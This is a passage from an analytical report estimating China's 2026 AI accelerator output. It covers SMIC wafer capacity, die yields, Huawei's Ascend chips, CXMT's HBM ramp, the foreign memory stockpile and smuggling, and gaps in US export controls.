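Repeated patterning slows production because each cycle adds coating and etching steps, and the fab needs extra exposures to cut the long parallel lines into separate wires. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fab's lithography machines can make 1.2 million exposures a month. The fab can finish 20,000 wafers a month if each needs 60 exposures, but only 15,000 if each needs 80.

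The extra steps also ruin some dies, because successive patterns must line up to within a few nanometres and any step can leave a particle behind. If a hundred extra steps each ruined one die in a thousand, together they would ruin almost 10% of the output.

### Why Huawei made its dies smaller

Yield, the share of dies that work, falls steeply as dies get larger. If defects land at random and a single one ruins a die, the yield is the probability that a die has none:

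Y = exp(−A × D)

Here A is the area of the die in square centimetres and D the average number of defects per square centimetre. Epoch AI illustrates the effect with the Kirin 9020, a phone processor of 137 square millimetres, and assumes a yield of 70%. The defect density follows from that:

D = −ln(0.70) ÷ 1.37 ≈ 0.26 defects per cm²

The table applies this density to larger dies. The number of dies per wafer comes from a standard approximation that leaves out incomplete dies at the edge.

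| Die | Area (mm²) | Dies per wafer | Yield | Working dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9020 | 137 | 459 | 70% | 321 |
| Ascend 950 (one of two) | 400 | 143 | 35% | 51 |
| Ascend 910C (one of two) | 665 | 80 | 18% | 14 |
| Near the maximum size | 800 | 65 | 12% | 8 |

At this defect density, one wafer supplies enough dies for seven 910Cs or 25 Ascend 950s. The 950 is weaker, at 0.51 H100e against the 910C's 0.76, but a wafer of 950 dies provides about 13 H100e, compared with 5 for a wafer of 910C dies. Huawei could use the larger die while many of its 910C dies came from TSMC, whose process was more mature. It has to rely much more on SMIC for the 950, and Epoch AI considers yield the likely reason for the smaller design. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* similarly argues that Chinese designers in general can get reasonable yields and large volumes by joining small dies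 with advanced packaging.

The 70% is an assumption, and the real figure for the Ascend 950 isn't public. With half the defect density, the yield would be 59% for the 950's dies and 42% for the 910C's, so the smaller die would have less of an advantage. The formula also underestimates the yield of large dies, because real defects tend to cluster and designers include spare cores so that they can sell dies with a faulty core. The table is therefore more reliable for comparing two designs than for predicting SMIC's output.

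### How many wafers China can process

Estimates of China's capacity at this level differ by more than a factor of two. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, put SMIC's capacity for 7 nm-class and better processes at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called this conservative. In February 2026, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei put the output of all Chinese chipmakers at less than 20,000 wafers a month, according to Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026). The chipmakers aim to reach 100,000 within one to two years and add another 500,000 by 2030.

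Part of the difference may arise because SMIC owns some machines that it can't yet use. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* quotes SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, as saying that some key tools might stand idle in 2026 because the supporting equipment hadn't been bought yet. The article also cites an estimate by the bank UBS of 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month for all Chinese processes at 28 nm and below, which would leave far fewer for 7 nm. Nikkei's figure therefore seems the safer guide to output in early 2026, although it relies on unnamed sources.

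Other factories could add to SMIC's output. Huawei is building its own, and Patel and colleagues cited reports that these might together produce more than SMIC by 2026. That looks too optimistic, since Tom's Hardware reported in February 2026 that Huawei-linked companies were still building pilot lines and development capacity. Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, was due to reach several thousand 7 nm-class wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong on government orders, so controls aimed at SMIC alone will become less effective.

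Huawei also had a large stock of foreign dies. Patel and colleagues estimate that it obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of export controls. Epoch AI identifies the intermediary as Sophgo, a Chinese company that bought about $500 million worth of 7 nm wafers in 2024. The older Ascend 910B uses one of these dies and the 910C uses two. Patel and colleagues count roughly two million dies in Huawei's 2024 and 2025 shipments, so the TSMC stock alone could have covered both years, even after some packaging losses. They expected the stock to run out by about mid-2026.

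### When dies could become the tightest limit

Even without that stock, the 1.5 million accelerators that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026 would need less than half of Nikkei's 20,000 wafers a month. They contain three million dies, which would take about 4,900 wafers a month at 51 working dies per wafer. An estimated 430,000 of the accelerators are 910Cs, and if SMIC had to make their larger dies too, the total would rise to about 8,600.

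High-bandwidth memory was scarcer than processor dies. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that Huawei could make about 300,000 910Cs in 2026 with the memory available to it, and over five million if it had enough memory for every die. The forecast of 300,000 proved too low, partly because Huawei designed the 950PR to use ordinary memory, but the gap between the two figures is so large that dies were probably not the tighter limit. This is consistent with China's requests in trade talks, where its officials asked Washington to relax the memory controls and, according to Patel and colleagues, didn't ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC.

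There are signs that dies are getting scarcer. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, call SMIC's 7nm capacity a more immediate constraint on replacing Nvidia than the ability to design chips, but they don't compare it with memory. James (2026) reports in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* that SMIC used 93.7% of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and was raising prices. That figure covers the whole company, including its many older production lines, as does the record third quarter described by Ma (2026) in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*. In Ma's article, the AI-related products that SMIC named were power, memory and controller chips rather than AI processors.

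How soon dies become the limit depends on memory supply. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about 1 million H100e in 2028 if it has only Chinese-made memory. At 13 H100e per wafer, this would take 6,400 wafers a month, which SMIC could supply even on Nikkei's estimate. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for Chinese memory in 2030, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100e and need 77,000 to 115,000 wafers a month. Denser processes and fewer defects could roughly halve that requirement, but it would still be several times Nikkei's figure for early 2026. Without a large expansion of SMIC's capacity, dies would therefore become the limit some time between 2028 and 2030.

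It could happen sooner if Huawei smuggles in more memory or uses ordinary memory in more of its chips. Competing designers and phone processors also use wafers that Huawei might want.

### Equipment controls and their gaps

SMIC can't expand that much without many more machines, most of which still come from abroad. US controls ban a short list of the most advanced tools, such as EUV machines, from all of China. The controls are stricter for some factories, especially those on the Entity List, the US government's register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled goods.

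Export controls on individual factories have been easy to evade. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) describes two SMIC fabs joined by a bridge with an automated track that can carry wafers between them. One fab was on the Entity List, but the other could import advanced tools because it officially made only older kinds of chip. In Shenzhen, a company that wasn't on the list was building a clean room across the street from a listed maker of advanced processors. Patel et al. estimated that Huawei's network of factories would spend $7.3 billion on foreign equipment in 2024, making it the fourth-largest buyer in the world.

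American toolmakers could also ship from factories in Malaysia or Singapore, provided that no US citizens or residents took part. The December 2024 rule extended US jurisdiction to some tools made abroad but exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which have their own controls. According to Patel and colleagues, when Washington adds a restriction, those two countries often follow about six months later or not at all, and Chinese companies stockpile in the meantime. In September 2025, ASML could still sell its older NXT:1980 DUV machines to China, even to some SMIC sites, although the machines can make 7 nm-class chips.

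A production line needs every type of machine, which limits the value of stockpiling. Zhao's idle tools suggest that one missing type can leave many others unused. Restricting a few tools that nobody else makes may therefore be more effective than restricting a long list of factories.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the Affiliates Rule in September 2025 to make evasion through unlisted companies harder. The rule automatically extends the restrictions to foreign companies at least 50% owned by listed parties. BIS suspended it for a year that November (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). The day before the rule was due to return on 10 November 2026, BIS extended the suspension through 10 January 2027, according to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026). The new date matches that of the extended trade truce with China, under which Beijing has suspended its own restrictions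 on rare earth exports (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027*, 2026). The rule will take effect in January unless BIS acts again.

If it does, it will close only some of the gaps. The rule adds together the stakes of several listed parties, so holdings of 30% and 20% are enough to trigger it, according to National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule*. But it counts only ownership, so a listed company that owns less than half of a factory can control it through board seats or contracts without triggering the rule. The rule could therefore miss friendly neighbouring firms like those in Shenzhen.

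### China's own lithography machines

China is also trying to replace the imports, and has come furthest with DUV. Aishengna, a state-owned company in Shanghai, has started series production of immersion DUV machines, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*. It reportedly planned to build about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027 for customers including SMIC. The machines need more testing and remain far behind ASML's. They would matter most if the Netherlands stopped selling or servicing DUV machines. ASML's finance chief has already warned that the MATCH Act, a proposed US law on chip tools, would push China to build its own tools, The Vanguard USA reports.

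EUV is much further away. Engineers in Shenzhen completed a prototype in early 2025, using some components from older ASML machines. It produces EUV light but had not made a working chip when Jacobs described it. The government wants it to make a working chip by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. Huawei's Richard Yu confirmed in October 2026 that China was developing EUV machines but gave no date, according to iXBT's *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026).

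The same month, iXBT reported in *Китай впервые показал прототип собственного источника EUV-излучения для передовой литографии* (2026) that the start-up Landau Flint had shown an EUV light source in Shanghai. The company claims an output of more than 15 watts and expects to reach series production in three to five years. ASML introduced sources of about 250 watts in 2018 and 2019. A 15-watt source would take about 17 times as long to expose the same layer, because exposure time rises as power falls. The real difference is probably larger, since The Vanguard USA cites an assessment that Landau Flint measured its output at the plasma, before the collecting mirrors absorb some of the light. A complete machine also needs extremely precise optics and a stage to move the wafer.

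### Stacking processor layers

Huawei plans to get past the density limit by stacking logic vertically. Its LogicFolding technique splits a block of processor logic between two dies and bonds the dies face to face, joining copper pads on one directly to pads on the other. These connections can be much denser than the solder bumps in most memory stacks. Some signals can then take a short vertical path instead of crossing the die along a wire, so the chip runs faster and needs less circuitry to boost signals.

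The first product is the Kirin 9050 Pro, a phone processor that Huawei presented in its Mate 90 series on 1 October 2026. Huawei claims that this year's Kirin has 54% higher density, 41% lower power use and a 13% higher peak clock speed. Epoch AI expects Huawei to refine the method on several more generations of phone chips before using it in an accelerator, the Ascend 990, in 2030. Nvidia is expected to stack processor layers in 2028, using a much denser TSMC process.

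Huawei wants to match the transistor density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031. But it divides the number of transistors in all layers by the area of one layer, and the transistors remain larger and less efficient. Ahmad and Wagner convert Huawei's target to 295 million transistors per square millimetre on the measure they use for other chipmakers. By Huawei's method, AMD's stacked MI450X would reach 460 million in 2026.

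Large accelerators are also much harder to stack than phone chips. If Huawei bonds whole wafers together, it can't pick out the good dies first, and both dies in a stack have to work. At the yields in the table, 49% of Kirin stacks would work, compared with 12% for a die the size of the 950's and less than 2% for an 800-square-millimetre die, not counting bonding failures. Testing dies first and placing the good ones individually would avoid much of this loss but would be slower. Heat is another problem, because a phone processor draws perhaps 10 watts and an Ascend draws hundreds.

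Export controls hinder wafer bonding less than lithography. China can still import most bonding machines, and its memory maker YMTC already bonds wafers this way. But some of the tools for connecting three or more layers are restricted, and Huawei may need a third layer to reach its 2031 target.

LogicFolding also does not increase the number of transistors SMIC gets from each wafer. An Ascend with two full layers would need twice as many working dies as a single-layer chip of the same width, so if Huawei succeeds in 2030, it will need even more wafers from SMIC.

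## High-bandwidth memory and packaging

A processor die from SMIC can't work as an accelerator until another factory joins it to memory. The fastest accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but in 2026 Chinese factories could supply far less HBM than processor dies. Huawei has filled most of the gap with slower memory and with HBM imported before the US controls.

### How manufacturers build a stack

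HBM consists of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. In most computers, DRAM sits on separate chips and connects to the processor through fairly narrow channels on the motherboard. HBM instead stacks DRAM dies and connects them vertically, an approach that AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* traces to work the chip designer AMD began in the mid-2000s.

A memory maker first produces DRAM dies on a wafer. Machines etch deep, narrow holes through the silicon and fill them with copper to form vertical wires called through-silicon vias. The factory glues the wafer to a carrier, grinds it down to about 50 micrometres and cuts it into dies. A bonding machine then stacks the dies on a base die, a logic chip that manages the traffic between memory and processor. Tiny solder bumps connect each layer to the next. The factory tests the dies before stacking them, then tests the finished stack.

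The vertical wires allow a very wide connection to the processor, and the width provides most of the speed:

bandwidth = number of data pins × speed of each pin ÷ 8

HBM3E, the generation that earned most of the industry's HBM revenue in mid-2026, has 1,024 data pins per stack. At 9.2 billion bits per second per pin, and with eight bits to a byte, a stack delivers about 1,180 gigabytes per second. It holds 24 gigabytes with eight layers of DRAM or 36 gigabytes with twelve.

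### Why stacking multiplies losses

One bad layer usually ruins a whole stack. Testing the dies beforehand keeps most bad ones out, but thinning, handling and bonding can damage a good die later, and the other layers are then lost with it. If y is the share of dies that pass the first test, p the chance that a layer survives stacking and n the number of layers, the share of the original dies that end up in working stacks is:

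usable share = y × pⁿ

The table shows the second factor, pⁿ, for stacks of different heights. Twenty layers are on the industry's roadmap.

| Chance that each layer survives | 8 layers | 12 layers | 20 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92% | 89% | 82% |
| 97% | 78% | 69% | 54% |
| 95% | 66% | 54% | 36% |

A manufacturer can build tall memory stacks at a tolerable cost if it loses one layer in a hundred, but if it loses five in a hundred, it discards a third of its eight-layer stacks and nearly two thirds of its twenty-layer stacks.

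China's largest DRAM maker, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), is closer to the bottom row. Only 20–30% of its HBM3E is usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, the South Korean market leader, according to two people cited in Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. HardverFokusz.hu's *2026 végén indul a CXMT HBM3E tömeggyártása* (2026) gives yields of 30% for making the dies and 70% for the later steps. Its wording is confused, but the two numbers multiply to 21%, which is within the Reuters range. If they are right, about 95.6% of layers survive stacking, and CXMT would lose another tenth or so of its stacks by going from eight layers to twelve, a smaller problem than the low yield of its dies.

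### Joining memory to the processor

The packaging factory places the processor dies and memory stacks on the interposer, then attaches the interposer to a substrate, which connects the package to the server's circuit board. TSMC calls its version of this process CoWoS, for "chip on wafer on substrate".

Packaging losses also multiply with each part attached. Huawei's Ascend 910C has two processor dies and eight memory stacks. If each of these ten parts has a 98% chance of being attached successfully, 82% of the packages will work, which is close to the 80% that Epoch AI assumes for Huawei. A failed package can ruin eight good stacks, so a packaging yield of 80% can waste a fifth of the memory stacks, which are the scarcest component.

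Huawei will depend on packaging even more in the next two years. It plans to quadruple performance between the Ascend 950 and the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, but Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to raise transistor density by only 20%. Most of the remaining 3.3-fold increase has to come from larger dies or more dies in each package, so there will be more parts to attach and each failure will waste more value.

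China is stronger in packaging than in lithography. Foreign chip companies have outsourced assembly to Chinese firms such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian for decades. Besi, a Dutch company whose machines bond dies directly to one another, made 45% of its sales in China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half. Epoch AI treats such figures from equipment makers as a noisy market signal.

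### What the December 2024 rule forbids

SK Hynix took 50% of world HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and the American company Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research figures reported by Reuters. SK Hynix and Samsung are South Korean, so a US ban covering only American exports would have achieved little.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls high-bandwidth memory made outside the United States through its foreign direct product rule, which extends US jurisdiction to certain goods that foreign companies make with American technology. According to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), these memory stacks now fall under US rules if they meet the rule's conditions on product and user. BIS justified the control by pointing to the memory capacity and bandwidth that AI models and supercomputers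 need.

Export controls apply to high-bandwidth memory with a memory bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS's December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*. Assuming that an HBM3E stack covers about 120 square millimetres, its density is around 10, five times the limit. Covington associates the limit with HBM2, a much earlier generation, so the control covers any memory a designer would want for a new accelerator. Memory below 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimetre can qualify for an exception, but HBM3E is far too dense. BIS's *§ 740.25 License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* restricts the exception to exporters that are based in the United States or certain partner countries and have no Chinese parent company.

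Controls on the machines for making HBM have more gaps. Epoch AI lists machines that etch the holes for the vertical wires as only partly covered, because the rules restrict those made by the American company Lam Research but not those made by its Japanese competitor Tokyo Electron. Machines for filling the holes with metal are controlled, but those for cutting wafers and for temporary bonding are not. Patel and colleagues add that the controls restrict the best South Korean stacking machines, but that CXMT can use older, slower ones without much extra cost. CXMT also stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024 because it expected to be put on the Entity List, but it was still not on it in September 2025. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron stack their own memory, but in China packaging firms such as JCET and Tongfu are building capacity to do it for CXMT, so restrictions on CXMT alone would not cover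 them.

### The foreign stockpile

Chinese companies had time to prepare for the HBM control. The press had reported the coming restrictions for months, and although the rule took effect on 2 December 2024, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C71* (2024), a notice to exporters, gives 31 December as the compliance date for most provisions. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung, which had found few Western buyers for its HBM, shipped 7 million stacks to China in December alone. They put Samsung's direct deliveries at 11.4 million stacks and China's total from all suppliers at 13 million.

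Epoch AI starts from the same 13 million, at 16 gigabytes each, and assumes that 80% went to Huawei. The older Ascend 910B needs four such stacks and the 910C eight. With a packaging yield of 80%, the account looks like this:

Huawei's share: 13 million × 0.80 = 10.4 million stacks

used by the end of 2025: (300,000 × 4 + 610,000 × 8) ÷ 0.80 = 7.6 million stacks

left for 2026: 2.8 million stacks, enough for 280,000 910Cs

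Smuggled memory probably went into some of the 2025 chips, which would have saved enough of the stockpile for another 150,000 910Cs. That explains the 430,000 chips in Epoch AI's forecast for 2026. The number of stacks left over depends heavily on Huawei's assumed share. If that share were 70% instead of 80%, only 1.5 million stacks would have been left, enough for 150,000 chips before counting the smuggled memory.

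Patel and colleagues expected the shortage to arrive by the end of 2025, while Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the last stacks during 2026. Either way, the stockpile can't support production in 2027. It was also of little use for Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950DT, because most of the stacks were eight-layer HBM2E, which is too slow and has too little capacity for that chip.

### CXMT's planned ramp

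CXMT is the main hope for replacing the imports. It is the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker and raised 57.9 billion yuan ($8.6 billion) when it listed in Shanghai in July 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *China's CXMT starts HBM3E production amid US semiconductor curbs*. It has plenty of ordinary DRAM capacity, but the difficulty is converting production lines to HBM and making working stacks on them.

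The wafer figures below are SemiAnalysis estimates. Epoch AI uses them in its model as the rate reached at the end of each year. The last column shows how much of CXMT's HBM Epoch AI assumes Huawei will get, given growing demand from Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba.

| Year | Wafers started for HBM per month | Share of CXMT's DRAM wafers | Huawei's share of the HBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5,000 | – | – |
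| 2026 | 30,000 | 8.6% | 75% |
| 2027 | 55,000 | 13.1% | 70% |
| 2028 | 100,000 | 20% | 65% |

These rates translate into finished accelerators slowly. If CXMT climbs steadily from 5,000 to 30,000 wafers a month during 2026, and a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip, only about 110,000 wafers contribute to that year's accelerators, compared with 360,000 for a full year at 30,000 a month. In Epoch AI's own model, the ramp and the delay together reduce output by a factor of four. Low yield reduces it further: at 25% usable, 30,000 wafers provide about as much memory as 11,000 would at SK Hynix's 70%, if the dies are otherwise alike.

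Epoch AI also counts a smaller Chinese producer, XMC, which it assumes makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT, all of it for Huawei. Together the two would supply enough HBM for about 240,000 Ascend 950DTs in 2026. Each chip holds four stacks, so that many chips would need 960,000 working stacks, plus extra to cover those lost in packaging. Patel and colleagues had forecast about 2 million stacks from CXMT.

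Even the lower of these forecasts now looks too high. *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) found on 25 November that no Chinese maker was yet producing HBM in volume. That fits a late-October Reuters report that CXMT had sent HBM3E samples to several chip designers and expected to begin limited production within two months. In tests, the samples performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3. Alibaba's chip division and Cambricon were testing the memory for products planned for 2027, when CXMT aims to expand capacity. A Counterpoint analyst quoted by Asianet Newsable calls CXMT's HBM "unproven at scale".

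It is too early to rule out CXMT starting 30,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of December, because those wafers wouldn't become accelerators until spring. But there is little sign of the roughly one million finished stacks that Epoch AI's forecast for 2026 requires. If the ramp slips by a year, CXMT would be starting 55,000 wafers a month at the end of 2028 instead of 100,000, and memory would remain Huawei's tightest limit for longer.

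A single large cluster could use this entire supply. DeepSeek's planned 160,000 950DTs need 640,000 stacks, two thirds of what Epoch AI expected all Chinese makers to produce in 2026. To match the 146,000 H100s in the Grok 4 example, a developer would need about 286,000 950DTs, which require more than 1.1 million stacks.

### Grey-market memory and Huawei's own designs

Huawei ships 950DTs with memory it describes as its own design, called HiZQ 2.0. Downing points out that Huawei hasn't named the manufacturer. The memory could come from small batches made by CXMT or XMC, or from smuggled foreign stacks.

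In November 2026 The Information reported that Huawei had told some customers that its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, would use mostly Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and had asked some of them to find the memory themselves. Stan (2026) summarises the report in *HBM smuggling* and notes that it hasn't been independently verified. It relies heavily on anonymous dealers and cites no shipment volumes or seizures. Both South Korean companies say they comply with the export rules, and SK Hynix says it hasn't supplied Huawei since 2020. Still, a company with a secure domestic source would have no obvious reason to ask customers to find their own memory, so the report is at least consistent with the delays at CXMT.

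A Shenzhen broker quoted in the same report put the price of one HBM3E unit at about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. If a unit is one stack, the four stacks in a 950DT would cost $16,000, compared with the roughly $20,000 that Epoch AI considers a reasonable price for the whole accelerator. Many stacks also crack or warp in transit, so buyers pay for some that don't work.

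The quantity of smuggled memory is much harder to establish than its price. Epoch AI estimates that it could support about 80,000 950DTs in 2026, but calls the figure highly speculative. Epoch divides the unusual revenue of two Samsung distributors allegedly involved in the trade by a price of $15 per gigabyte. The broker's price comes to $110 to $170 per gigabyte. Some of that is surely the middlemen's margin, but if the distributors also charged more than $15, they sold less memory than Epoch estimates, enough for fewer chips.

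High prices also limit how far smuggling could grow. Epoch AI considers a case in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM as it gets from Chinese makers in 2028. This would cost over $40 billion at $15 per gigabyte, which Epoch AI already regards as implausible, and nearly $300 billion at $110 per gigabyte.

Huawei is also working on a different kind of HBM, which it will present at a chip conference in San Francisco in February 2027. Its paper's title, given in Yicai Global's *Huawei, CXMT Challenge South Korean Rivals in Advanced Memory Chip Research*, describes a stack with 4,096 data pins, built-in memory controllers and five bonded layers. The HBM4 standard has half as many pins, according to UA.News' *Huawei plans AI memory with 4,096-bit interface*.

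More pins could suit a manufacturer with less advanced technology because each pin can run more slowly. With 4,096 pins, each needs to carry only 2.3 billion bits per second to match an HBM3E stack with 1,024 pins at 9.2 billion. But the design relies on bonding whole wafers, so bad dies end up in the stacks, as they do in LogicFolding. If 90% of the dies on each wafer work, all five layers will be good in 59% of the stacks, and if 80% work, in only 33%. Spare circuits can rescue some faulty memory dies, but Huawei hasn't published its yield. TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that didn't establish how close the design is to production, so it can't be counted as supply for the next year or two.

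### Does training need HBM?

Huawei responded to the shortage by selling the same processor with two kinds of memory. The Ascend 950PR was in volume production in early 2026, when CXMT made very little HBM but large amounts of LPDDR, a cheaper and slower memory common in phones. Epoch AI infers that the 950PR uses memory similar to LPDDR. In a purported photograph of the chip, the memory modules sit too far from the processor dies to be HBM. The 950DT, due in the last quarter of 2026, uses HBM and comes with 144 or 96 gigabytes at the same speed. Epoch AI thinks the 96-gigabyte version has eight-layer stacks instead of twelve-layer ones, because CXMT is more likely to be able to make eight-layer stacks.

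Whether the cheaper version would do for training depends on how often the processor has to go back to memory. Dividing peak speed by bandwidth gives the number of operations a chip can perform in the time it takes to read one byte:

| Accelerator | Peak speed, 8-bit (trillion operations per second) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Operations per byte read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 1,000 | 1.6 | 625 |
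| Ascend 950DT | 1,000 | 4.0 | 250 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 3.3 | 600 |

An 8-bit parameter is one byte, and the forward pass uses it for two operations per token. A 950PR has to use each parameter it reads from memory on about 313 tokens to keep its arithmetic units busy, and a 950DT on 125.

During pre-training, a chip can easily keep its arithmetic units busy because the text already exists, so it can process thousands of tokens together and use each parameter thousands of times per reading. The same applies to prefill, the stage of inference for which Huawei sells the 950PR. When a model generates text, however, each new token depends on the one before it. A chip serving one user must read every active parameter to produce a single token, which occupies less than 1% of the arithmetic units on either version. Serving many users at once lets the chip use each parameter reading for all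 of them, but it must still read each conversation's stored record of earlier text separately.

If this argument is right, a developer could pre-train a large model without any HBM. The table supports it more strongly than the 950PR's reputation suggests. The 950PR is slow in both arithmetic and memory, but its ratio of bandwidth to arithmetic is about the same as that of the H100, on which developers have trained many frontier models. Some parts of training depend on memory speed, including the sparse-attention step that ran so poorly in the T-Rex project, but this is also true on Nvidia's chips.

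Patel and colleagues reject slower memory for leading models because of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. In this stage, the model writes many answers to a problem, a program or another model scores them, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make the better answers more likely. Most of the computing goes into writing the answers, so reinforcement learning needs memory bandwidth just as serving users does.

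An example with invented numbers shows the size of the effect. Suppose a chip has to read 64 gigabytes for each round of tokens. This takes 40 milliseconds on a 950PR and 16 on a 950DT. An answer of 30,000 tokens, including the model's reasoning, then takes 20 minutes on the 950PR and 8 on the 950DT, and the training software has to wait for the answers before it can learn from them. If g is the share of a whole training run that 950DTs would spend on this kind of generation, the same number of 950PRs would need:

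relative time = (1 − g) + 2.5 × g

With g at 20%, the run takes 1.3 times as long, and with g at 50%, 1.75 times. Slower memory therefore lengthens the run more as the share of reinforcement learning grows, though a developer could offset the delay with more chips. Patel and colleagues call such memory "not suitable", which is a stronger claim than this arithmetic supports.

A developer could also split the work, pre-training on 950PRs and generating answers on 950DTs. The supply of HBM would then limit reinforcement learning and serving users, which would compete for the 950DTs, while pre-training would depend mainly on the supply of processor dies. Nobody has publicly shown a frontier-scale run split this way. Huawei seems to regard slower memory as a stopgap, since its roadmap through 2029 has no plan to expand the use of slower memory and raises bandwidth to 14.4 terabytes per second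 with the Ascend 970. Epoch AI thinks the roadmap could change if the HBM shortage becomes severe enough.

### The shortage outside China

Nvidia has the largest HBM allocation in the world, and memory limits it too. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia takes 52% of the world's HBM in 2026 and has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese makers supply to Huawei. From these figures one can estimate the world's output:

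Huawei's Chinese-made HBM: 240,000 chips × 96 GB ≈ 23 million GB

Nvidia's HBM: 23 million × 73 ≈ 1.7 billion GB

world total: 1.7 billion ÷ 0.52 ≈ 3.2 billion GB

That is roughly 90 million stacks of 36 gigabytes each, a figure derived from Epoch AI's model and subject to its uncertainty. If Chinese makers delivered less than forecast, the real gap is larger than 73-fold.

Nvidia's 2026 supply of 1.7 billion gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory comes to about 285 gigabytes for each of the 5.9 million accelerators it is expected to produce. The same supply would be enough for only 1.7 million of its planned Rubin Ultra chips at the originally planned 1,000 gigabytes or so each. Nvidia is now considering versions with as little as 192 gigabytes, according to reports cited by Epoch AI. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron plan to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on factories through 2030, but Epoch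 AI expects Nvidia's share of the output to fall to 44% in 2027.

Packaging capacity has to grow as well, even if the number of accelerators doesn't, because packages are getting larger. TSMC's largest packages in 2026 have 5.5 times the area of the biggest die that a lithography machine can print, and its roadmap raises this to 14 times in 2028. With a maximum die of about 850 square millimetres, a 300-millimetre wafer has room for at most 15 packages of the 2026 size but only five of the 2028 size. If Nvidia made all of its 5.9 million accelerators at the largest size, it would need about 33,000 packaging wafers a month in 2026, before any losses. The same number of accelerators would need 98,000 a month in 2028, so TSMC would have to triple the capacity it gives Nvidia. Each of the later packages would hold about two and a half times as much silicon, so the computing power per wafer wouldn't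 fall in proportion to the number of packages.

Nvidia can respond to scarce memory by building chips with more computing power per gigabyte, since TSMC can make it denser processor dies. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in computing power per gigabyte to grow from 2.7 times in 2026 to 9 times in 2028, while its advantage in usable HBM shrinks from 73 times to 11. Huawei could also use less memory relative to computing power, but it would then need more processor silicon for every HBM stack, and SMIC's wafer output could become the limit before Chinese memory makers have caught up.

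## How much computing power Chinese chipmakers can supply

Memory supply limits how many accelerators Huawei can finish in 2026. Epoch AI's public model, which is based on this limit, gives a median forecast of 1.5 million Ascend accelerators for the year, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, compared with 5.9 million Nvidia accelerators, equivalent to 23 million H100s.

### From memory to chips to H100e

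For each source of memory, the model first gives a number of chips:

chips = usable memory × packaging yield ÷ memory per chip

It then converts the chips into H100 equivalents (H100e). The sources have to stay separate because each suits a different accelerator. The units below are Epoch AI's medians, and the last column is based on the speeds given earlier.

| Accelerator | Source of its memory | Units | H100e |
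|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Ordinary memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign stockpile, stretched by HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |

The last column adds up to 870,000, close to the published total. The 950PR, which Huawei designed for processing prompts, accounts for about 44% of it. A year's supply of the more versatile 950DT equals only 160,000 H100e, slightly more than the 146,000 in the Grok 4 example.

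A third of the units use foreign memory, and those units provide over 40% of the computing power. Once the stockpile runs out, Huawei has to replace most of that memory before its output can grow.

### How firm the forecast is

Half of the units in Epoch AI's estimate come from a press report that Huawei planned to ship 750,000 of its 950PR chips. Epoch AI adopted the number after checking only that CXMT makes enough ordinary memory for hundreds of thousands of them. The estimate's total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. But both reports concern Huawei's own plans, so the match is weaker support than agreement between independent sources would be.

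The 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM are doubtful for a different reason, since CXMT is late in starting volume production. That figure is also for the 96-gigabyte version, and the same memory would be enough for only 160,000 chips with 144 gigabytes each. Even if Huawei finished none of these 950DTs in 2026, it would still make 1.26 million accelerators worth about 750,000 H100e.

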